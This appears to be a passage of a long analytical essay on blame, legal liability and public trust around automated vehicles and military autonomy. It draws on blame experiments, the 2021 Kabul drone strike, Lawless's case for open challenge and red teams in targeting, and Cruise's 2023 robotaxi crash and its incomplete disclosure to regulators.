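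Experiments can show whether people tend to blame the human when a human-machine team causes harm. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, presented hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car, and the other monitored it and could intervene. Each driver could be a person or a machine.

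When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed whichever one it was. In the first study, making the mistake added 64 points on a 100-point scale, while being human added only 2. The results changed when the main driver headed towards the pedestrian and the monitor failed to intervene, so that both were at fault:

| Study | Participants | Material | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
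|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The first three studies combine ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility. Most of the difference came from people blaming a machine less when it shared the driving with a person. In the second study, the car or its maker received a combined rating of 75.6 when the car drove alone, 59.5 when it drove with a human monitor and 48.5 when it monitored a human driver.

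Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, who would then have too little pressure to improve their cars. The effect went in the same direction in all five studies, which is good evidence that it exists. But it was less than 3 points out of 100 in the only nationally representative sample, which is a weak basis for predicting verdicts.

A manufacturer can owe large damages even when a jury places most of the blame on the human operator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided a case in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and the car hit a parked SUV and killed a woman standing nearby. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

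### The same crash with a different driver

Other researchers have found the opposite, that people blame machines more. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had 198 people in one study and 317 in another read descriptions of crashes caused by a lone driver, which was a human in half the descriptions and a machine in the other half. Participants blamed machines somewhat more for the same mistakes, although the second study was inconclusive for simple situations. The difficulty of the situation affected blame much more. In the second study, average blame was 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones.

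Franklin and colleagues found little support for the idea that people are harsher on machines because they think machines drive better. Their participants expected mistakes more from the machines than from the humans.

Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), found that whether people blame a driverless car more than a human driver can depend on whether the manoeuvre was legal and how urgent it was. In their British experiments, a car crossed the centre line to avoid an obstacle or keep traffic moving. When crossing was illegal, the 152 participants blamed the driverless car more. When it was legal, a separate group of 129 blamed the driverless car more only in emergencies, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and not when there was time to decide.

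The outcome had a larger effect than the type of driver. For a legal crossing, blame averaged 3.9 out of 10 after a collision and 2.2 after a near miss. The difference partly reflects what the researchers told each group. The collision group learned that staying in lane would have turned out better, and the near-miss group that it would have turned out worse. Still, the difference suggests that a company's decision can look reasonable until a chance event, such as someone reversing out of a driveway, leads to a collision.

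These results conflict less than they seem because the studies made different comparisons. Awad and colleagues compared two parties to one crash, while Franklin and colleagues compared two separate crashes. Suppose people give a lone machine 75 points of blame and a lone human 70, but give the machine only 55 when a human was supposed to be watching it. They would then blame machines more in one experiment and less in the other without changing their minds.

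In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) asked a UK-representative sample of 988 people about failures in driving and air traffic control. Participants blamed the AI more when it was a tool or had full control, but blamed the human more when the AI was a "trainee" that its human supervisor failed to correct. The model of blame would predict the supervisor's blame, because a supervisor has a duty to catch mistakes. Participants nonetheless trusted the humans more in every role, so harsher blame doesn't necessarily mean lower trust.

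The difference in blame between people and machines may disappear when they act without a supervisor. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) described people and machines acting independently in driving, medicine and military decisions. Across three studies with 628 participants, people blamed whoever had broken a rule, whether human or machine.

Some people blame even those who could not have prevented the harm. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属* ("Attribution of responsibility for accidents involving fully automated vehicles") reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, that compared passengers in driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis after the vehicle had injured a pedestrian. None of the passengers controlled the vehicle, but participants held those in driverless cars more responsible. They may have thought that someone who chooses a driverless car should foresee that it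 could fail. By that reasoning, a robotaxi passenger would have a duty to foresee failures despite having the least information about the car's faults.

### Pilots as parents

Some operators expect to take responsibility for their machines willingly. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about working with an autonomous teammate. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it if it acted unethically. If it did so once they considered it mature, they would probably lose trust in it. They would then want to understand how it had reached its decision and to see signs that it was improving, but they doubted that they could follow a machine's reasoning.

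Fourteen interviews can reveal a way of thinking that a questionnaire would have missed, but they can't show how common it is. If 7 of 14 randomly chosen pilots held a view, the true share among all pilots could be anywhere from 23% to 77%. A view held by one pilot in ten would have a 23% chance of not coming up (0.9^14). The pilots were also predicting how they would react to a teammate that most pilots had never flown with.

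Studies of simulated teams give reason to doubt those predictions. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, people worked with a simulated teammate that committed ethical violations. They trusted it less afterwards, though they would still rely on it for tasks, and neither apologies nor denials restored their trust. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes similar losses of trust in military simulations when an AI harmed civilians. These participants may not have thought of the machine as immature, so the pilots could still be right about themselves. Even then, such patience may not be desirable, because the people harmed by an "immature" weapon have no reason to share it.

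The parental attitude could also hurt the pilots. *Conscientious Centaurs* argues, on theoretical grounds, that soldiers who work closely with autonomous weapons may come to feel morally responsible for what the weapons do. This would be a form of Elish's crumple zone in which operators blame themselves.

### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 limits a person's liability for how a car drives itself. To qualify as self-driving, a car must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it, and a company must be responsible for how it drives. The person who may have to take over, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding that arise from how the car drives itself. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, including insurance, and becomes responsible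 for the driving again if the car signals them to take over and the notice period runs out.

The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains that a car with no user-in-charge will also have a licensed operator, who keeps it roadworthy and deals with breakdowns. An earlier British law makes the insurer pay injured victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to establish who was responsible before they are compensated.

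The Act's safety standard is the careful and competent human driver. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reported that ministers had proposed ten principles for applying this standard. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government plans to have the remaining regulations ready by the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested the immunity.

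Responsibility will depend heavily on the handover from car to user-in-charge, which the draft principles in the UK government's *Automated Vehicles* leave to other rules. If users-in-charge who had been reading reacted like the drivers in the takeover experiment, nearly a fifth of them would, with 5 seconds' notice, become legally responsible again before they had control of the car. Ten seconds would give almost all of them enough time to take control.

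### Fault in American courts

American rules vary by state. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator for the purposes of traffic law, whether or not anyone is aboard. In California, police had no driver to ticket when an empty robotaxi broke traffic law, but since 1 July 2026, state law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

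Injury claims mostly go through ordinary negligence and product-liability law, in which a jury may divide fault between the parties. Suppose a delivery robot causes a pedestrian $100,000 in losses. A juror wants to assign 50% of the fault to the company, 20% to its remote supervisor, 20% to the robot and 10% to the pedestrian. The law does not allow jurors to assign fault to a robot, so the juror has to reassign its 20%. If it goes to the company, the pedestrian can recover $90,000 in a state that deducts the victim's share. If it goes to the pedestrian, the amount falls to $70,000. In the few states that bar recovery by any victim who was at fault, the pedestrian gets nothing in either case.

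Nguyen and colleagues tested where people's blame goes when an AI cannot bear it, using 199 American mock jurors and invented cases involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping. At first, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that it could not bear fault, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the AI's user in 27% to 73% of these judgements, depending on how the researchers counted. The cases did not involve vehicles, and the mock jurors did not deliberate together as real jurors do. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that the blame people place on machines will automatically shift to the companies behind them.

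The researchers suggest making companies and users who deploy AI without reasonable care jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from any one of them. This would help a pedestrian whose award depended on a remote supervisor with no money, but it would not restore the $20,000 lost when a juror reassigned the robot's share of the fault to the pedestrian.

### Human judgement over force

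Under military rules, people remain responsible, and operators have no equivalent of Britain's immunity. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

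In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, Krause (2021) found that neither the UK nor NATO saw a need for a new treaty, provided that designers complied with international humanitarian law. Krause also noted fears that autonomy would erode responsibility. This could happen in criminal law, for example, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. A commander who reasonably deployed a well-tested weapon might not have committed a crime if it mistook a bus for a troop carrier, though the state could still owe compensation.

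Naming a responsible person does not give that person control. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot supervising uncrewed wingmen could receive targets in rapid succession and overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly marked as an enemy. If checking a target takes 10 seconds and the software proposes 12 a minute, the pilot can check only half of them. An inquiry that examined only the pilot's approval would miss the people who set that pace and had far more time to consider its effects.

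## Open challenge as a way to correct official risk assessments

Lawless (2022), in *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception*, argues that organisations would make fewer mistaken strikes and similar errors if they let people contest official risk assessments before acting on them. Prevention matters because assigning responsibility after a strike does not help the people it killed. Lawless calls an official engineering assessment a "risk determination" and contrasts it with the risk perceptions of other people, such as analysts in the same command or residents near a waste site.

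Lawless reasons that nobody can tell in advance which view of an uncertain situation is right. An organisation that suppresses competing perceptions therefore loses information that might have exposed its mistake. Machine learning can't replace this information, because what it learns depends on the context of its training data. Autonomous human-machine teams need a process in which opposing views are openly debated and a majority decides between them. The process should test public fears as well as official claims, since an unfounded fear can grow until people abandon a system that works.

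### The Kabul drone strike

Lawless's main example took place during the American evacuation of Kabul. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. In a briefing, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, described what happened three days later (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In 36 hours, commanders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of them conflicting. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly.

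On the morning of 29 August, up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and its occupants collected a bag. The drones followed the car around the city for eight hours. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for an American aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) used 66 pages of the military's first investigation to show how analysts interpreted what they saw.

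| What the analysts saw | How they read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at the compound to collect a bag | A visit to an ISIS-K safe house | Ahmadi picking up a laptop from his boss's home |
| Men carefully loading containers into the car | Explosives | Canisters of water for Ahmadi's family |
| An "erratic route" across the city | An attempt to avoid cameras | Ahmadi driving colleagues to and from work |
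| A fireball after the missile hit | A bomb in the car | Probably a propane or gas tank |

The computer bag looked especially suspicious because the airport bomber had used one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

At 4:51 p.m. the Corolla pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. New intelligence suggested that the attack would not come until the next day, one witness told investigators, but the team feared losing the car. At 4:53 a Reaper fired one missile. It killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

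People made this decision. A crew flew the drone remotely, analysts interpreted the video, and the commander of a strike cell in Qatar had the authority to fire. The case shows how people with plenty of sensors can misread a scene, but it is not direct evidence about targeting software. Lawless acknowledges that the drones then in use were not autonomous, and argues that checks will matter even more once machines select targets themselves.

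Within three hours of the strike, analysts had concluded that at least three children were dead. Central Command nonetheless said that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later called the strike "righteous". On 10 September *The New York Times* published an investigation, based on video and interviews with more than a dozen of Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues, that found no evidence of a bomb. A week later McKenzie called the strike a mistake.

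The newspaper's part in that reversal is hard to isolate, because the military had finished its own first investigation at about the time the article appeared. McKenzie said the military had used some of the newspaper's material. At the least, the article made the original account very difficult to defend.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then interviewed 29 people under oath. His report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it. Said found no violation of law. He blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. The three recommendations in the summary are procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing and a review of how teams check for civilians. Lawless reports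 that Said also recommended a red team, an independent group assigned to argue against the prevailing interpretation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* also attributes the red-teaming proposal to Said.

### What a challenge could have changed

A good red team would have asked how often an innocent driver does the same things. An observation supports a suspicion only to the extent that it is more likely if the suspicion is true:

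odds after = odds before × (chance if guilty ÷ chance if innocent)

Suppose the odds that this was the bomber's car were initially 1 to 99, and that the bag, the containers and the winding route were each twice as likely with a bomber as with an aid worker. The odds rise to 8 to 99, or about 7%. If analysts treat each observation as ten times as likely with a bomber, the odds become 1,000 to 99, or 91%. These invented figures show how three weak clues can look like near proof when analysts overrate each one. The car was also a weak clue, because the Corolla is Afghanistan's most common vehicle, according to Just Security.

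A red team with only the strike cell's information would have missed other facts. The cell didn't know that one of Ahmadi's stops was an American aid group's office. A CIA drone detected children moments before impact, but the warning did not arrive in time. The military investigation, as Airwars quotes it, found that trees and an overhang had limited the view of the courtyard. Better communication would have helped more with these problems than a dissenter with the same information.

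The official summary also gives only partial support to Lawless's account of suppressed perceptions, because it mentions no analyst who objected and was overruled. If nobody had doubts, protecting dissenters would not have helped, and the remedy is to assign someone to look for reasons to doubt the assessment. Lawless's second military case fits his account better. In 2019, an American air strike near Baghuz, Syria, killed a crowd that included women and children. An evaluator in the Pentagon inspector general's office said that leaders seemed determined to bury the matter and that he eventually lost his job because of his criticism. The *Times* also reported that units were assessing the harm from their own strikes.

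Lawless calls the Kabul assessment rushed, while McKenzie insisted it was not. The team watched the car for eight hours, but Said pointed out that analysts usually have days to learn a target's routine.

Waiting was also risky, because the threat was real. The military had followed the wrong car, but the next day attackers fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota, about 200 metres from the compound where the surveillance had begun.

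### Two nuclear-waste boards

Lawless's evidence for majority voting comes from citizen boards that advised the US Department of Energy on cleaning up military nuclear waste. The department set up nine of these boards after its mismanagement of the waste had badly damaged public trust. The board at Hanford, in Washington State, sought consensus, while the one at Savannah River, in South Carolina, decided by majority vote. Lawless reports that cleanup accelerated at Savannah River and slowed at Hanford, and treats the difference as a natural experiment that favours majority rule. Under consensus, a few members can block what everyone else wants, so Lawless later renamed it "minority rule".

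The mechanism is plausible, but two sites can't establish it. If the voting rule had no effect, the majority-rule site would still have come out ahead half the time. Comparing all nine boards could provide much stronger evidence. If five used majority rule and four used consensus, and every majority-rule board outpaced every consensus board, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 126.

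The sites also differed in ways unrelated to voting. Hanford has 177 underground waste tanks and Savannah River has 51. Construction of Savannah River's plant for turning liquid waste into glass began in 1983, about a decade before the boards existed, while Hanford's plant did not start making glass until 2025. The boards only advised, so money, engineering and regulators could easily have mattered more. Lawless had also worked as an engineer at Savannah River, publicly criticised its waste practices and later served on its board, which gave Lawless detailed knowledge of that site and a reason to think well of it.

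Speed is an incomplete measure of success, because a board could speed up a cleanup without estimating the danger any more accurately. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed 69 mock juries the same murder trial and varied how many of the 12 jurors had to agree. Juries that needed only a majority finished sooner but discussed the evidence less thoroughly than juries that needed unanimity.

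The best rule depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose five reviewers judge a proposed strike independently. Each has a 30% chance of recognising a wrong target and a 10% chance of objecting to a correct one:

| Rule | Wrong strikes stopped | Correct strikes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 83% | 41% |
| Three objections are needed | 16% | 1% |

Majority rule would let most of the wrong strikes go ahead, whereas a veto would stop most of them but also many correct ones. In Kabul, where a mistake was irreversible, there was a strong case for letting one well-founded doubt delay the missile, although delay could also have led to deaths. At a waste site, where leaking tanks get worse while people argue, majority rule is more attractive. Lawless draws the same lesson from both cases, but they support different rules. Lawless does concede that a majority can act on emotion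 or disregard evidence, and that a red team may be needed to test its conclusion.

### The entropy trade-off

Lawless also derives the value of open challenge from an inequality about teams:

Δ(SEP) × Δ(MEP) ≥ C

In physics, entropy production measures how fast a process uses up energy that could have done work. Structural entropy production (SEP) covers the energy a team spends on holding itself together, for example on quarrels or on members it doesn't need. Maximum entropy production (MEP) covers the energy it puts into its mission. Δ stands for the uncertainty in each quantity. The uncertainty in a team's structure multiplied by the uncertainty in its performance can't fall below a constant, C. This resembles the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, under which the more precisely a particle's position is fixed, the less precisely its momentum can be.

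Lawless concludes that a team whose members fit together well wastes little on structure and can perform at its best, but this doesn't follow from the inequality. If C is 12 and a team reduces its structural uncertainty from 4 to 2, the minimum uncertainty in its performance rises from 3 to 6. Its results become harder to predict, but their average could stay the same or fall.

The inequality is also very hard to test. The 2022 paper describes the product as a constant whose value is "unknown presently", while the 2024 version treats that constant, C, as the product's minimum. If three teams had products of 7, 12 and 30, those results would refute the first version but fit the second with any C up to 7. If a fourth team had a product of 5, a defender could lower C to 5. A real test would have to estimate C from one set of teams and then look for a team in another set whose product fell below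 it.

The researchers would also have to measure the entropies. A person at rest gives off roughly 100 watts of heat whether they are planning a mission or arguing about it, so measuring heat can't separate structure from performance. Lawless relies on substitutes, such as whether oil companies and armed forces employ more people than competitors doing the same work. Lawless found more of this redundancy in less free countries, but that correlation measures neither side of the inequality.

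Low structural entropy can also have opposite meanings. Lawless attributes it to well-matched teams, but also to teams held together by coercion and to spies who avoid disturbing the group they have joined. Unless researchers can tell these cases apart before they see the results, almost any outcome will fit the theory. *Orchestrating Synthesized Human and AI-Agentic Workflows* (Lawless, Brambilla and Russell, 2026) still lists as an open question how to characterise the fit between a team's skills and its tasks. The case for open challenge doesn't depend on the inequality, because experiments can test dissent directly.

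### Experiments on dissent

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of management students analyse a business case. Groups with built-in conflict, such as a devil's advocate who attacked the proposal, made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. This fits Lawless's view that consensus can suppress useful disagreement. The consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to work together again, which suggests why organisations might prefer consensus anyway.

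Sincere disagreement seems to work better than an assigned devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a more balanced way than groups with a devil's advocate. In an experiment by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), a role-playing critic prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

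A dissenter can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked groups to choose between job candidates, and divided the information so that no member could identify the best one alone. Groups that began with a disagreement chose the best candidate more often, even when nobody had favoured that candidate at the start. Disagreement apparently made members share and examine more of what they knew. This is encouraging for a strike cell whose colleagues hold different information, but only if those colleagues can join the discussion.

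These participants faced no danger and had time to talk. Their tasks also had answers the researchers could score, whereas a strike team may never learn whether a strike it called off would have been a mistake.

### Red teams in the Pentagon

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) ordered military commands to set up red teams to combat bias in targeting. It describes a red team as an independent group that can serve as a "devil's advocate", which is the weaker form of dissent in the experiments. Requiring a red team to object to every strike would make the problem worse, because a commander could then learn only from its reasons, not from the fact that it objected.

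The plan also recommends structured techniques for analysts, but the evidence for them is mixed. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to use a standard method for comparing rival hypotheses or to work without it. The method did not consistently reduce confirmation bias.

The Army reopened a red-team school and held its first course in August 2023. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. Officials then proposed large cuts, and the Army stopped funding the school's instructors. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the department had not fully met any of the objectives, although the Joint Staff says one was complete. The evaluation measures how far the department carried out the plan, not whether red teams prevented mistaken strikes, which would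 require comparing similar operations with and without them.

A red team also needs someone to act on its findings. A first-hand account in War on the Rocks describes a team that questioned whether Afghan forces would prove capable and whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would lose power as soon as planners expected. The planners acknowledged the team's alternatives, but they had no clear process for turning them into formal plans and were not required to show them to decision-makers.

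### Public debate and false alarms

Another difficulty with open public debate is that the people who take part may not represent everyone else. In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national debate on genetically modified crops. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and most were hostile to the crops. When Pidgeon and colleagues surveyed a representative sample, they found much more ambivalence. The objections raised in the debate were real, but fewer people held them than the questionnaires suggested.

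Choosing participants to reflect the population reduces this problem. In 2017 South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, after giving them information and time to question experts from both sides. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 36.6% to 59.5%, and the government resumed construction. These figures overstate the change, because 35.8% were undecided at first and 57% of those with an opinion already favoured finishing the reactors. The final question required a choice, so deliberation may mainly have helped undecided people to decide. The vote also didn't measure whether participants' estimates of the danger became more accurate.

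Debate can make risk estimates less accurate when people learn about a danger from each other. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe an "availability cascade", in which an alarm seems more plausible each time someone repeats it, so more people repeat it. Some who doubt the alarm keep quiet to protect their reputations. In such a case, open debate suppresses dissent, the harm Lawless wants it to prevent.

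In an experiment by Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), the first person in a chain of ten read balanced articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and discussed it with the second, who then talked to the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people reshaped them to fit their own views. The later participants could not check the original articles, whereas a well-run public hearing would make such sources available to everyone.

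Participants in a debate can guard against cascades by writing down their own estimates before they hear anyone else's, and by tracing each claim to its origin. For example, a thousand posts about one robotaxi video are evidence of one incident. The same check applies to officials. The 60 intelligence reports before the Kabul strike were strong evidence of an attack only to the extent that they came from separate sources.

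## What moves perceptions towards or away from the evidence

Posts about a robotaxi crash can change what the public believes and what regulators do, even when the posts add no evidence. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk as a framework for such effects.

### How an event gains or loses weight

Most people learn of a crash second-hand, from reporters, company spokespeople, regulators, campaigners and friends, who each pick out part of the story, interpret it and pass it on. Kasperson and colleagues called these sources "amplification stations" and expected a story to grow when coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public and the details are dramatic. It also grows when the event looks like a sign of wider trouble. A software fault in one robotaxi may be present in thousands of others, whereas a bus driver who falls asleep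 is weak evidence about other bus drivers.

The reaction can itself cause lost sales, lawsuits and stricter rules, even for companies that had no part in the event. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released little radiation, but it hardened American opposition to nuclear power and led to stricter regulation. Risks can also come to seem smaller as people pass on information about them, which the framework calls attenuation. Ordinary road deaths are an example, since few make national news.

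Renn and colleagues tested parts of the framework in 1992, using data on 128 hazard events. Public perceptions and responses were more closely related to people's exposure to a hazard than to the size of the risk as experts usually measure it.

Early critics objected that the word "amplification" suggests that experts judge risk correctly and everyone else distorts it. For example, NHTSA's school-bus investigation supports their objection, because the media report behind it drew official attention to a real fault. The framework is also better at explaining a reaction afterwards than at predicting which crash will cause one.

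### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

Slovic argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. For a 1993 paper, he asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nearby nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news changed trust much more than good news. The only positive item with a large effect was the creation of a local advisory board with legal authority to shut the plant down.

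Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose that a safe robotaxi fleet has one injury crash per million trips and a dangerous fleet has ten, and that nobody knows which kind is operating in a city. A crash on a given trip is ten times as likely with the dangerous fleet, so it should multiply the odds that the fleet is dangerous by ten. A trip without a crash is almost equally likely with either fleet, so it should multiply the odds that the fleet is safe by only 1.000009, and it takes about 256,000 such trips to offset one crash.

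People misjudge a fleet's safety when they leave out its uneventful trips, and news coverage usually reports a crash without them. A record of one crash in a million trips favours a safe fleet over a dangerous one by about 800 to 1, because the 999,999 uneventful trips far outweigh the crash.

Later research suggests that the asymmetry varies. In a 2004 study, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon had 396 people in Britain judge news about genetically modified food. They found the asymmetry, but people's existing attitudes to the food influenced how they took the news. Mathew White and Richard Eiser reported in 2005 that the pattern depended on the hazard and on whether the news concerned a specific event or a general policy. Trust can also recover quickly, as it did in the simulated drives of Kraus et al. once the car had driven for a while without further errors.

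*Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* cites research in which news of an autonomous-car accident reduced trust most among people who had been positive about the cars. They then stopped tweeting about the cars' advantages. These people had the most trust to lose, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they reacted more strongly to the same facts.

### Cruise in San Francisco

The best-documented loss of trust in a robotaxi company followed a crash involving a driverless Cruise car on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

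About a twentieth of a second later, the vehicle moved off again. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was pulling the vehicle over, which its designers had intended as a safety measure. The vehicle dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It stopped only because one of its wheels was slipping, and could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

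Cruise emphasised the Nissan's part in the crash, and without the Nissan it would not have happened. But the Cruise car had sped up while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time the car arrived. According to the technical report, the car could still have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as the Nissan's impact sent her back into its lane.

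More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed outsiders. What those outsiders learned varied:

| Audience | Date (2023) | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco officials | 3 October | Showed the full video and discussed the dragging |
| California DMV | 3 October | Did not mention it; the DMV says it learned of it from another agency |
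| NHTSA, by video call | 3 October | Did not mention it; that part of the video failed to play |
| NHTSA, in writing | 3 and 11 October | Left it out of both reports, but sent the full video on 3 October |
| News media | 3 October | Showed a video that ended at the moment of impact |

The evidence that Cruise meant to deceive regulators differs between its spoken and written disclosures. Cruise announced that its law firm had interviewed 88 people and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the spoken briefings. Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that the firm also represented Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that its report did not discuss GM's internal discussions. Cruise's written report to NHTSA led to a criminal charge. The company accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to pay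 $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

### The crash and the concealment

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company then stopped driverless operation everywhere, recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut 24% of its workforce. Teoh and colleagues attribute the end of the programme to the crash itself, but Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging.

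In its order, the DMV found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The crash alone could have justified a suspension, because any car with the same software might have driven off with a person underneath it. In August the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a milder collision with a fire engine, which suggests that it was willing to act on a crash even when nothing had been concealed. It might have halted the cars sooner if it had known on 3 October about the dragging.

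The concealment probably did more than the dragging to determine how long the suspension lasted and who lost their jobs. A regulator relies on the company for nearly all its information about a driverless car, so one serious omission casts doubt on everything else the company has reported, even if a software update fixes the dragging.

Either cause is even harder to link to the end of Cruise's robotaxi business. GM stopped funding it in December 2024, 14 months after the crash, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion. But Cruise might have competed better if it had not spent most of those months off the road.

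An experiment could separate the effects of the injury and the concealment on public opinion. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four news reports, in which the car does or does not drag the pedestrian and the company does or does not disclose everything at once. Comparing opinions between reports that describe the same injury but differ in disclosure would show the effect of concealment.

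Support for autonomous vehicles grew in San Francisco despite the Cruise incident. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) reports that it rose from 44% of residents in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF is an advocacy group that welcomes the cars, so its polls deserve some caution, but changes of more than 20 points are hard to reconcile with the idea that lost trust rarely returns. Residents gave safe driving as their main reason for supporting the cars.

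### What a ride changes

Several studies have measured people's attitudes before and after their first encounter with an autonomous vehicle. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, sent 30 people on a 40-minute trip through Guangzhou, China, in a commercial taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a 7-point scale (95% interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to pay rose by a similar amount among men but did not clearly change among women.

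*Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* found more trust and less suspicion among 85 older adults after a shuttle ride. Their intention to use such vehicles also rose, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception*, people rated an autonomous wheelchair 0.45 points higher for safety after trying it, and their intention to use it rose by 0.90 points.

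Pedestrians' trust can change too. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 people repeatedly cross a road in Guangzhou for 20 minutes among working robotaxis and ordinary traffic. They report that trust rose, especially among people who were more comfortable dealing with the robotaxis. However, participants were asked about that comfort only after the crossings, so a good experience may have raised both their reported comfort and their trust.

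None of the cars in the two Guangzhou studies failed, and neither study had a comparison group or followed up with participants. Some of the increase may have come from participants sensing what the researchers hoped to find. Two experimenters also sat in the taxi with each rider, which may have reassured them.

The larger problem is that one ride gives almost no evidence about crash risk. In the example of the two fleets, an uneventful trip barely changes the odds that a fleet is safe, because a car ten times as dangerous would nearly always have given the same smooth ride. Riders do learn how the car brakes, how it responds to pedestrians and whether they enjoy the trip, and these are good reasons to feel more comfortable. If their estimate of the crash rate also becomes more accurate, it is because the fleet happened to be safe.

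Chang and colleagues also found that people who reported more careless crossing habits trusted the robotaxis more. They suggest this is because these people had seen the cars respond safely to their mistakes. A pedestrian who relies too much on that response may step out when no car could stop in time.

### Riders, residents and self-selection

Surveys show much larger differences between riders and non-riders. Pew Research Center found that 40% of Americans who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. TBD National Center found that 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others.

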